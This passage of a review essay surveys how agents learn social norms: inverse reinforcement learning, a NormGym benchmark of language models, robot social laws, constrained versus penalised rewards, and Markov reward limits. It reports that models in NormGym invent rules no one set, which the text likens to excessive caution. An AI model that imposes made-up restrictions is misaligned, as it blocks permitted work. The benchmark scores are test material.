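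For each human pair, the researchers found the most common combination of rows on each map and noted which row each person used. People's rows on the first map were clearly related to their rows on the second (χ²(4) = 27.45, p < 0.001). If people had planned from scratch on the second map, their first row would not have helped to predict their second.

Ho and colleagues then looked for the mixture of the three simulations that best matched what people did. It gave goal-relative features a weight of 0.79, entrance-relative features 0.21 and agent-relative features 0. These weights describe the participants' choices as a whole, so they don't mean that 79% of people thought about their goals. They suggest that people relied on fixed landmarks and not on where they were relative to their partner.

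However, all three simulations were norm learners, so comparing them tests only which features go into norm learning, not whether it occurs. An individual habit could produce the same pattern. Someone used to walking above her goal might do the same on a new map without expecting anything in particular from her partner. Ho and colleagues themselves describe landmark-based features as an "asocial" representation.

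Both experiments also made the inference unusually easy. Because the players knew they had the same private reward, a norm learner could attribute any pattern that this reward did not explain to the norm.

### When private rewards are unknown

The newcomer to a town doesn't know what everybody there wants. She sees the effects of private rewards and the norm bias only in combination, and this creates an *identification problem*. Take any function f(s) and move it from the norm bias to everyone's private reward:

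[R_individualᵢ(s) + f(s)] + [R_norm(s) − f(s)] = R_individualᵢ(s) + R_norm(s)

The total is unchanged, so everyone behaves exactly as before in every environment, however long she watches. The new norm bias is still shared, because f is the same for everyone. If everyone in town dislikes getting their shoes wet, she can include that dislike in the norm bias and the model will fit just as well.

Assuming that the norm is shared helps distinguish it from tastes that vary, but not from tastes that everyone has. If half the town dislikes wet shoes and the other half doesn't care, the difference must come from their private rewards, because a term they all share can't produce it.

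In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) model one person's reward in each task as a similar sum of a known reward for that task and an unknown part that the person brings to every task. The learner can't identify the unknown part from one task but can from a well-chosen series. In their proof, the person can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero. The learner sets the reward for staying and watches what the person does. If a man leaves the grass even when the reward for staying is 0.5, being on the grass must be worth −0.5 or less to him, so the learner can try 0.75 next. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so after ten choices, a range from −1 to 1 has shrunk to a width of about 0.002.

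This method can measure very precisely how much someone dislikes being on the grass, but not why. Amin and colleagues put general preferences, such as wanting to stay healthy, into the same unknown part of the reward function as moral and legal principles. The total is enough to predict what that person will do in new tasks, but separating preferences from norms matters for predicting other people. A visitor may dislike wet shoes as much as the locals do without sharing their norm, and the locals would still dislike wet shoes if the norm disappeared.

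Expectations make the problem worse when several agents interact. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the theory of identification for single agents can recover only an average reward for each of an agent's actions, because the actual reward depends on what the other agent does. In the driving game, a driver who gets a bonus b for keeping right, and who thinks the other will keep right with probability p, expects to gain this much by keeping right instead of left:

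22p − 11 + b

Suppose an observer works out that a driver's expected gain from keeping right is 8.8. The driver may have no norm bias and be 90% sure that the other driver will keep right, or he may have a norm bias of 8.8 and no idea what the other driver will do. It therefore mattered that the newcomer's five cars were alone on the road, because in traffic a driver with no norm bias would also keep right if he expected everyone else to.

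An inferred reward can reproduce the behaviour and still be wrong. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms with a known reward for the task plus a "common-sense" reward, such as one for moving at a certain speed. They then tried to recover the common-sense reward from the arms' movements. When they used a single task, the agent trained as part of the recovery process copied the speed. But a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task.

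Rewards learned from one kind of task transferred badly to others. New agents reached 82–93% of the target speed on the kind of task that the reward came from, but only 20–50% on other kinds. Learning from several kinds of task at once produced a reward that new agents could use. A learner can therefore match past behaviour without having found the right norm bias, so a better test is whether the inferred bias works for a new agent with a different task.

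### A lawn nobody crosses

For weeks, a newcomer watches people walk around a lawn between a library and a café, although cutting across it would save a minute. They may have a norm bias against walking on the grass, dislike wet shoes, or fear that someone will tell them off. All three explanations fit what she has seen, but they predict different behaviour if conditions changed.

| Why people walk around | If the grass dries | If nobody is watching | If others start to cross |
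|---|---|---|---|
| **They dislike wet shoes** | They cross | No change | No change |
| **They fear a telling-off** | No change | They cross | They cross if the others get away with it |
| **Unconditional norm bias** | No change | No change | No change |
| **Conditional norm bias** | No change | No change | They cross |

None of these tests is decisive alone. When other people cross the grass, they also show that it is dry, so someone who only cares about her shoes might follow them. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to tell people how wet the grass was. The norm might also exist to protect soft turf, and it would then lapse in dry weather, as a dislike of wet shoes would.

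The hardest case is an unconditional norm bias. The table predicts no change for it, or for a private taste unrelated to rain, such as enjoying the sight of untouched grass. The newcomer needs other kinds of evidence to tell the two apart.

One kind of evidence is how people react when somebody crosses the lawn. Someone who only dislikes wet shoes has no reason to scold a stranger for getting his wet. But if nobody crosses, nobody gets scolded, and the best evidence of a norm is missing. The newcomer may have to walk across the grass herself to see how people react. Even if nobody objects, there may still be a norm, because people with an own-conduct norm bias don't care what she does.

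If people in the next town have the same weather and shoes but walk across their lawn every day, a universal taste is less likely to explain why people here avoid theirs. Researchers can also ask people how appropriate it is to cross the lawn and pay them for matching one another's answers, a method Krupka and Weber used.

The newcomer could also make the opposite mistake. If everyone has a conditional norm bias but expects others to cross the grass, they will all cross, and the newcomer could conclude from the muddy track that there is no norm.

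Another difficulty is working out how much the norm forbids. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, infer safety constraints by looking for actions that would have earned a demonstrator more reward but that they avoided. They warn that a learner who sees only one task tends to infer that everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden. If the newcomer only watches people walk from the library to the café, she may decide that an acceptable alley behind the café is also off limits.

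Watching people on other errands helps, because someone will eventually use the alley, while the lawn will stay empty even when it is on the quickest route. But identifying a constraint completely can require observing very varied behaviour. One condition that Kim and colleagues prove sufficient requires a different policy for every combination of state and action. For one agent on a grid of 15 squares with five possible actions, that means 75 policies, each of which would earn more reward without the constraint.

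In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues use changes of context to separate norms from tasks. Their learner has one reward function for the task and another for each norm, and it estimates how much each norm matters in the current context. A privacy norm, for example, applies when a household robot enters a bathroom where someone may be present, but not when it enters the kitchen. If behaviour changes with the context while the task stays the same, the learner attributes the change to a norm. This works only if the context doesn't affect private rewards, but rain on the lawn does affect them. Guo and colleagues also assume that the people the learner observes comply with the norms, but the newcomer can't rely on that.

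People seem to be good at weighing explanations like these against one another. Chen and colleagues ran six experiments in which 1,554 participants in total read short stories about two people. In one story, the pair go to a food truck and either leave without eating, fetch a knife to divide a burrito, or bite from the same burrito without cutting it. In Chen and colleagues' model, the choice depends on how much the pair want the food, how much effort each option takes and how uncomfortable it would make them. Discomfort is lower in more intimate relationships.

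Participants who read that two people had bitten from the same burrito inferred that they were close. They inferred this less strongly if the pair badly wanted the burrito or if a knife was hard to get, since either would also explain why they didn't cut it. The model's predictions in these experiments correlated at 0.987 with participants' average judgements. A simpler model, in which sharing food is just a sign of intimacy, correctly predicted the direction of the inference but not the effects of desire and effort.

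Unlike the newcomer, though, these participants already knew what kind of contact is comfortable in which relationships. Chen and colleagues build this knowledge into their model as something everyone shares. With the shared part fixed, an observer can use behaviour to work out the rest.

### Hidden norms and public sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the newcomer's position. A model controls one agent in a simulated café, where the other agents run their own errands under an unstated norm. The 50 possible norms govern where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and how they share seats, doors and space. The norms are arbitrary so that models can't rely on what they already know. For example, one norm allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and another requires the queue to zigzag. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross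 visible to everyone marks it for one step.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn and keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then freeze that statement and give the newcomer new errands in the café and in a building it hasn't seen. To succeed, it must complete both of its goals without ever violating the norm. The researchers arranged each errand so that an agent that took the shortest path would break the norm.

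| | Success in the café | Success in a new building |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm** | 90.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the café more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. Li and colleagues also report a success rate of 88% for people, but this isn't comparable with the models' averages because it uses only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each attempted two of 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If four people each have a 50% chance of succeeding, at least one will succeed 94% of the time. Li and colleagues wanted the figure only to show that people can solve the tasks.

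The models learned mostly from their own violations. Their beliefs became more accurate after they received a red cross, improved less when another agent received one, and hardly improved when other agents complied. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a red cross, but gave up the belief only after one of its own moves received a red cross. Most human participants reported learning from others' behaviour, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

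A newcomer who thought that everyone had a separate norm would also ignore other agents' behaviour. This would waste most of the evidence in *NormGym*, where every agent is subject to the same norm. The best of four fine-tuning methods raised a small model's success rate from 0% to 13.7% on norms that it hadn't trained on, but the model still learned almost nothing from what others did.

The models also inferred norms that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split each final statement into separate rules and found that 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. In one case, the model correctly described how the queue should bend but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. This resembles the excessive caution that Kim and colleagues describe.

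Another of Li and colleagues' tests resembles the problem of the lawn. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, such as always leaving by the same door. Nobody received a red cross for departing from the habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, but did worse on the other two, which each banned a particular door. In one of those, it seems to have taken the other agents' habit of pausing after each move as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way. A shared habit can therefore mislead an observer even when sanctions are public and immediate.

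*NormGym* tests whether a newcomer can discover what a norm requires, not whether it has a shared norm bias. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions. The newcomer gets a reward of 10 for each of its two goals and loses 20 for every violation. A newcomer that cared about the norm only to avoid that penalty could therefore still get a perfect score. The simulated agents that follow the norm don't weigh it against other rewards either, because the program that plans their moves gives every violation an infinite penalty.

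## Norms as external constraints

An *external constraint* is a limit on what agents may do that is set outside their reward functions. It can rule out violations as firmly as *NormGym*'s infinite penalty does, but it leaves the agents' rewards unchanged and reduces the set of policies they can choose from.

A constraint can remove forbidden actions from an agent's options or limit how often the agent may take them. Suppose a driver can save time by cutting through a park, which a norm forbids. The shortcut adds 3 to her reward on an ordinary day and 10 when she is late. If she has a norm bias that subtracts 4 for each violation, she stays out of the park on ordinary days, when cutting through would leave her 1 worse off, but cuts through when she is late, because she still gains 6. A ban would keep her out every day, while a limit of one violation every ten days would let her choose when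 to cut through.

### Social laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied the first kind of constraint. One of their examples was a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan all the robots' movements, and if the robots negotiated whenever they were about to collide, they might have to do so at every step. A *social law* such as "keep to the right of the path" prevents many of these conflicts.

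Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in every state where condition φ holds. The law leaves each robot with fewer actions but makes the results of the remaining actions easier to predict. For example, suitable traffic rules let a robot count on completing a left turn at a junction, where it might otherwise hit another robot.

A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also stop the robots from doing their jobs. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore have the designer list *focal states*, such as the places a robot may need to visit. They call a law *useful* if a robot in any focal state has a lawful plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other robots lawfully do. A robot with such a plan has to expect the others to obey the law, but it doesn't have to predict which permitted actions they will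 take.

The main example is an n-by-n grid where two robots collide if they occupy the same point. The first traffic law requires every robot to follow the same route, which snakes through every point on the grid and returns to the start. Robots never collide, even if they can't sense one another, but a robot may have to travel almost the entire route to reach the point next to it, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100-by-100 grid.

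The second law works only if robots can detect others one point away. It adds a network of one-way streets in alternating directions and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. More complicated rules govern movement in the blocks between the streets. If the grid is large and has relatively few robots, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long. Each robot can still decide where to go and in what order.

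Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that designing a useful law is, in general, NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem becomes easier under certain restrictions, for example when a robot's state divides into a few components, such as its location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each one. The designer also needs to solve it only once, unless the robots or their surroundings change.

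The same approach works in the two small games. With a ban on keeping left in the driving game, both drivers must keep right. With a ban on defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, both players must cooperate, even though each would still prefer to defect.

### A cap on expected violations

The second kind of constraint is usually modelled as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a framework that *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces to a 1999 book by Altman. The agent looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

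maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ κ

V_R(π) is the agent's expected reward under policy π, V_C(π) is the expected cost of its violations, and κ (kappa) is the cap on that cost. If each violation has a cost of 1, κ is the maximum expected number of violations.

Because the cap applies to an average, an agent may break the norm several times on one occasion if it breaks it rarely enough on others. A cap of zero bans violations altogether, because costs can't be negative and any positive probability of breaking the norm raises the average above zero.

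To solve the problem, researchers often combine the reward and the constraint in a single expression, called the *Lagrangian*. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) uses this form:

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ[V_C(π) − κ]

The non-negative number λ (lambda) is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For any fixed λ, the term λκ is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent maximises V_R(π) − λV_C(π). An agent whose norm bias subtracts λ from its reward for each violation would maximise the same quantity.

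A learning algorithm can find λ by raising it while the agent exceeds the cap and lowering it while the agent stays below. If the agent would stay below the cap anyway, λ falls to zero. This is an instance of *complementary slackness*. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the general rule that, at the optimum, either the multiplier is zero or the agent exactly meets the limit.

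### When a cap and a penalty agree

Suppose the driver is late one day in ten. The table shows her best policy under different caps and the fixed penalties that would lead to the same policy. For simplicity, it uses daily averages and ignores discounting.

| Cap on violations per day | Best policy under the cap | Penalty that gives the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Never cut through | Any above 10 |
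| **0.05** | Cut through on half of late days | None reliably |
| **0.1** | Cut through on every late day | Any between 3 and 10 |
| **0.5** | Cut through on every late day and 4/9 of ordinary days | None reliably |
| **1** | Cut through every day | Any below 3, including 0 |

A cap of 0.1 and a penalty of 4 have the same effect, but no penalty reliably has the effect of a cap of 0.05. With a penalty slightly below 10, the driver cuts through on every late day, and with one slightly above 10 she never does. At exactly 10, she is indifferent on late days, so cutting through on all of them is as good for her as cutting through on half.

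*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a task that resembles guard duty. A guard must spend at least a third of her time at each of two gates, but she would rather be in a hut between them. She can stay at a gate for as long as she likes, but must leave the hut after one step. She gets a reward of 1 for each step in the hut and a bonus for each step at a gate. If both bonuses are below 1, she returns to the hut every other step and doesn't spend enough time at the gates. If either bonus is above 1, she stays at the gate with the higher bonus forever. If both are exactly 1, she is equally happy anywhere, so her reward gives her no reason to divide her time correctly.

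Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the bonuses while the agent works. The longer the guard neglects a gate, the higher its bonus becomes, until she goes there. No single setting of the bonuses gives her the right policy, but she meets both requirements on average by switching between policies. The multipliers record how far behind she is, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add them to the state. A norm bias could represent "do your share of the washing-up" in the same way, with a feature that records how much of it an agent has done recently.

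Caps and penalties also differ when circumstances change, because a penalty fixes the reward lost per violation while a cap limits the number of violations. If the driver starts being late two days in ten, her violations double to 0.2 a day under a penalty of 4 but stay at 0.1 a day under a cap of 0.1.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) consider this a reason to prefer constraints for strict requirements in deep learning. In one of their examples, engineers want a neural network that uses at most half of its parameters. They can state that limit directly as a constraint, but a penalty only sets how much each parameter in use adds to the loss. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the same problem in one.

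For some problems outside reinforcement learning, the best solution under the constraint isn't even tied for best under any penalty. Ramirez and colleagues give an example: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals ε, but minimising cos x + c sin x always gives one of the two endpoints, whatever the multiplier c. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that for constrained Markov decision processes, the right policy is at least tied for best under the right multiplier, so the difficulty is picking it out from the policies it ties with.

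A ban is easier to reproduce. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a problem with constraints that must hold at every step is equivalent to an unconstrained problem with bounded rewards. For example, if an agent's private reward is always between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.95, its total discounted reward can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A penalty above 20 for taking a forbidden action therefore deters it every time, provided a permitted action is available. So a large enough norm bias can have the same effect as a ban if there is a known limit to what a violation could be worth.

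### When breaking the norm would avert a disaster

That limit is sometimes much higher than anyone expected. Suppose a child runs into the road, and a driver can avoid hitting her only by swerving to the left. Avoiding the child is worth 1,000 to the driver. If the driver's norm bias imposes a penalty of 4 for driving on the left, the driver swerves. If the penalty is above 1,000, or if something makes driving on the left impossible, the driver doesn't swerve.

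Under a cap on violations, the driver does best by saving them for when they are worth most. If emergencies are rare and the cap is above zero, she can plan to swerve whenever one happens and take fewer shortcuts to make up for it. If the cap is zero, she cannot swerve even in an emergency.

The designer of a ban can add an exception, such as "keep right unless someone's life is in danger". Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition allows this because each prohibition comes with a condition. But the designer has to think of the exception in advance, and the agents have to recognise when it applies. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that even a law against leaving garbage in public places assumes that agents can identify both garbage and public places.

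Bans can also leave an agent with no permitted action. If a van blocks the right-hand lane and the law forbids both stopping and driving on the left, the driver can't obey. If each violation instead carried a penalty, she would choose the one with the smaller penalty.

A norm bias can handle unexpected emergencies without a list of exceptions, but only if the agent's private reward reflects what is at stake. A driver who cares only about her journey time has no reason to swerve for the child. She might also cut through the park for a reason that nobody else would accept. A ban protects others when her judgement is poor, but it also stops her from breaking the norm when she has good reason to.

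Ramirez and colleagues worry that people may relax requirements without saying so. For example, developers may require a language model never to give an unsafe response, but train it with a fixed penalty for unsafe responses. The model may then give a few of them in return for being slightly more helpful, even though nobody openly agreed to that trade. Lowering the penalty can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit visibly changes the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may be more appropriate for preferences that are open to compromise.

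Most informal norms seem to act as finite norm biases rather than strict bans, since they allow exceptions. People would usually forgive a driver who swerved to save a child, or someone who jumped a queue to get help for a person who had collapsed.

### Why expect the others to comply?

*A Centralized Norm Synthesis and Norm Enforcement Framework* (Cheang, 2023) distinguishes two ways to enforce a norm, using terms from Jones and Sergot. *Regimentation* forces agents to comply, while *regulation* lets them break the norm but may punish them if the violation is detected. Regimentation gives agents less autonomy and may still fail to prevent violations in unforeseen cases.

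The two approaches also give a driver different reasons to expect others to keep right.

| What upholds the norm | Why she expects the other driver to comply | What could make her wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A concrete barrier along the middle of the road** | He can't cross it | There is a gap in the barrier |
| **A fine for keeping left** | He knows about the fine and wants to avoid it | He doesn't think anyone will catch him |
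| **A shared norm bias** | She believes he cares about the norm and expects her to comply | He doesn't have the bias, or expects her to keep left |

She can rely on the barrier without knowing anything about his motives. To rely on a fine, she has to assume that he wants to keep his money, which is a fairly safe assumption about a stranger. A shared norm bias requires her to know something less obvious about him.

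A fine still has to be large enough. If the police catch a fraction q of drivers who keep left and fine each of them f units of reward, the expected loss is qf, which affects behaviour in the driving game in the same way as a bonus of qf for keeping right. One driver can be certain that the other will keep right, whatever he expects her to do, only if qf is above 11. If the police catch one offender in five, the fine must be more than 55. With a smaller fine, she may still have to guess what he expects.

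Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots are a less clear case. In the mathematical model, a forbidden action has no possible next state, so a robot can't take it. In a real building, a robot's program may be the only thing that keeps it from driving on the left. Each programmer has to trust the others to follow the law, so the expectation of compliance still depends on people's motives. Shoham and Tennenholtz say they assume every agent obeys, and leave open how vulnerable their society would be to rogue agents.

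Like a fine, a barrier works only for as long as it is in place, because it doesn't change what an agent wants.

### A regulator that learns which norm to set

The designer of a social law chooses it in advance. Cheang, José and Sichman (2025), in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, instead use an outside regulator that learns which norm to set while the agents learn how to respond. They designed it for groups whose agents can't be assumed to care about one another and aren't allowed to punish each other. Cheang's dissertation gives the example of self-driving cars made by competing companies. Each company may want its cars to arrive first, but a car that retaliated against a reckless one could endanger its passengers.

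In the experiments, five players take turns consuming a shared resource, up to 1,500 units at a time. Their reward is what they consume, minus any fines. After every five turns, the resource R grows by

0.3R(1 − R/50,000)

The shared resource grows fastest at 25,000 units, when it adds 3,750, and stops growing once it reaches zero. Each player wants to take as much as possible, but if everyone does, it soon runs out.

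The regulator sets a limit on how much a player may take in one turn and a multiplier that determines the fine for exceeding the limit. It sees how much of the resource remains and how growth has compared with recent consumption. Its reward is the total amount the players consume. The players see the current limit and multiplier before they act. An episode lasts up to 1,000 turns, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

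If a player takes c units when the limit is l and the multiplier is m, the fine is (c − l)(m + 1). This leaves the player with

c − (c − l)(m + 1) = l − m(c − l)

With a multiplier of 1, someone who takes 100 units over the limit ends up with 100 fewer than someone who takes exactly the limit. The fine therefore works like an own-conduct norm bias that the regulator can adjust, except that it applies only if the person is caught.

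The dissertation reports that players without a regulator consumed about 21,000 units per episode. The resource started at 20,000 units on average, so they used it up almost immediately. With a regulator that acted every 100 turns, they consumed about 512,000. Keeping the resource at its fastest rate of growth throughout the episode would yield about 750,000.

The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the regulator's ability to learn. If every player took 400 units per turn, the resource would survive from any starting level used in the experiments and yield 400,000 units. Cheang and colleagues didn't test a fixed limit like this, and a real group might not obey it perfectly.

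The regulator did better when it could change the norm more often.

| Regulator acts every | Average total consumption | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **50 turns** | 610,000 | 175,000 |
| **100 turns** | 512,000 | 152,000 |
| **200 turns** | 378,000 | 215,000 |
| **500 turns** | 272,000 | 282,000 |

The highest figure comes from the 4,000th training episode. After that, consumption in the 50-turn version fell by about a third, which would put it below the 100-turn version. Cheang and colleagues suspect that unstable training caused the fall.

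Frequent changes might help for several reasons. A regulator that acts every 50 turns can correct a mistake before the resource runs out. It also gets more practice, because it makes up to 20 decisions per episode, compared with two for a regulator that acts every 500 turns. And because an episode continues until the end of the regulator's current period, players with a slow regulator spend more time learning after the resource is empty, when nothing they do matters. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

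In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the fine multiplier and let the regulator set only the limit, every 100 turns.

| Fine multiplier | Average total consumption | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 324,000 | 247,000 |
| **1** | 415,000 | 264,000 |
| **2** | 507,000 | 74,000 |
| **3** | 531,000 | 95,000 |

Harsher fines led to higher and more consistent consumption, but brought in less money because players broke the norm less. Players lost about 94,000 units per episode to fines at a multiplier of 0.5, compared with 44,000 at a multiplier of 2. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier gave no clear advantage over fixing it at 2 or 3. Cheang and colleagues don't know whether even harsher fines would continue to help, and according to the dissertation, very severe punishment could make it harder for players to learn.

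Any multiplier above zero should make a perfectly calculating player obey, since exceeding the limit always leaves that player with less on that turn. But players had to learn this by trial and error, and a small fine gave them only a weak signal. In the version where the regulator chose the multiplier, they learned to consume around the limit, sometimes above it and sometimes below. In one episode, the regulator set the limit too high, the players exceeded it, and the resource ran out. Regimentation would have stopped the players from exceeding the limit, but it couldn't have corrected the limit.

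The regulator also caught every violation. If it caught only a fraction P of them, players would gain on average by exceeding the limit whenever P(m + 1) was below 1, where m is the multiplier. That means catching fewer than half of violations with a multiplier of 1, or fewer than a quarter with a multiplier of 3. The dissertation leaves the effect of imperfect detection to future work.

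## Norms as explicit rules

A ban or a fine works only if someone can tell which conduct breaks the norm. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments this was easy, because a player either exceeded the limit on that turn or didn't. It is harder to tell whether someone has failed to return a favour, because that depends on what happened earlier and how long they have had to return it.

An *explicit rule* is a test that labels the history of an agent's conduct, meaning the states the agent passed through and the actions it took, as compliant or not. Oldenburg and Tan use two kinds of rule. A *prohibition* consists of a set of actions and an effect that they must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a square that has apples and lies in another agent's territory. An *obligation* consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline.

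Unlike an explicit rule, Ho and colleagues' norm bias depends only on the current state and gives an amount of reward instead of a yes or no.

### A deadline needs a memory

One of Oldenburg and Tan's obligations requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

Suppose a cleaner is standing on the bank and the river is 40% polluted. If the pollution passed 30% five steps ago, she still has time to act. If it passed 30% twenty-five steps ago and she has done nothing since, she has broken the rule. The current state is the same in both cases, so any reward that depends only on it is the same too.

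A weighted sum of features can approximate a rule that requires an agent to clean a polluted river by a deadline. A penalty of 1 for every step with the river over 30% polluted gives her a reason to clean it. But if she cleans it after 15 steps, she loses 15 even though she has met the deadline. The penalty also stops if somebody else cleans the river, whereas the rule requires her to do it herself.

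The usual solution is to add a timer to the state. Here the timer needs 22 values: off, one for each of the 20 steps, and overdue. "Overdue" is then an ordinary feature, and a negative weight on it penalises only cleaners who have missed the deadline. But one timer can multiply the number of states by 22, and three separate timers can multiply it by 22³ = 10,648.

Explicit rules still require memory, since anyone who applies this rule has to know when the 20 steps began. Some of Oldenburg and Tan's other rules, such as "pay someone if you haven't paid anyone for more than 10 steps", include a step counter in the trigger itself.

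Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) make the objection in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* with an example of only three states. It has the same structure as a shuttle route between a station and a hotel, with a junction in the middle. A driver coming from the station must continue to the hotel, and one coming from the hotel must continue to the station. If the state records only her location, she can't tell at the junction which way to turn.

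For any reward function over these three states, at least one optimal policy always takes the same turning at the junction. Such a policy breaks the norms more than half the time, rather than half the time as Arnold and colleagues say. If the driver always turns towards the hotel, her first trip is correct and every later one takes her back to where she came from. If she always turns towards the station, every trip is wrong. Without memory, the best she can do is follow the norms half the time, which requires tossing a coin at the junction.

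Splitting the junction into two states, "coming from the station" and "coming from the hotel", solves the problem. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting" and accept that it would work. They object that inverse reinforcement learning can't do the splitting, so someone has to know which part of the past matters before the learner can find the right reward. Including the agent's entire history in each state wouldn't work either, because the agent would never be in the same state twice, and what it learned in one state would not help in another.

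### What a Markov reward can express

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks such rewards can express. Mark Ho, first author of the 2016 norm model, was a coauthor.

A designer can list the acceptable policies and look for a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse, but Abel and colleagues prove that sometimes no such reward exists. Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state.

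Two friends who eat lunch and dinner together have a norm that each should pay for exactly one of the two meals, but it doesn't matter which. Suppose the state records only which meal it is. Let x be what a friend gains by paying for lunch instead of not paying, and y what she gains by paying for dinner.

| What she pays for | Reward |
|---|---|
| **Lunch only** | x |
| **Dinner only** | y |
| **Both** | x + y |
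| **Neither** | 0 |

Paying only for lunch must be better than paying for neither meal, so the reward x must be above 0. Paying only for dinner must be better than paying for both, so x must also be below 0, which is impossible.

The looser norm "pay for at least one" is easier to express as a reward. If x and y are both positive, every acceptable policy earns more than paying for neither. But paying for both earns the most, so the reward also encourages generosity that the norm doesn't require. Abel and colleagues found other cases like this, where a reward can rank all the acceptable policies above the rest but can't make them equally good.

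Another of their examples is the rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal in every square, so any zigzag of the two is also optimal, which breaks the rule. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it contains every policy that follows some fixed list of allowed actions for each state, and no others.

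Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws forbid particular actions in particular states. A Markov reward can express any norm of this kind, but it cannot express a norm where the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that these limits apply to a fixed description of the state. If the state at dinner records who paid for lunch, a reward can easily express the friends' norm. If the state on the grid includes the direction of the last move, a penalty for turning is enough. The results therefore show that the choice of state features matters more than it might seem, but they aren't evidence that norms can't be rewards.

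Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. Real norms are less arbitrary than random sets, so the proportion of norms that Markov rewards can't express may be much smaller.

Another theorem by Abel and colleagues matters more for Ho and colleagues, who want norms to carry over to new environments. Even if a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that find a common reward or report that none exists. A designer can therefore check in advance whether there is a common reward, but only for a known list of environments.

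In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little suggest a more general version of the timer, called a *reward machine*. It uses a fixed number of states to track what has happened so far and changes the reward accordingly. It can handle any norm that needs only a limited memory, including those about the river, the shuttle and the two meals. It can't handle "never accept more favours than you have returned" without a cap on the count, because the difference between favours accepted and favours returned could grow forever.

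### Permissions and conflicts

Suppose the group wants cleaners to be free to cross other agents' orchards on the way to the river. A norm bias can represent this permission only as the absence of a penalty, so crossing gets a reward of zero whether the group has permitted it or never considered it.

The simplest versions of *deontic logic*, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, don't make this distinction either, because they define "permitted" as "not forbidden". But a list of rules can include the permission as a separate entry, so if the group later bans everyone from crossing orchards, the permission can stand as an exception. If the group instead adds a penalty of 2 to a reward of zero, cleaners lose 2 like everyone else, unless someone adds a feature for them.

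*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* allows longer chains of exceptions, where one fact about the situation suspends a norm and another restores it. For example, a norm against crossing an orchard might exempt cleaners but still apply to them during the harvest.

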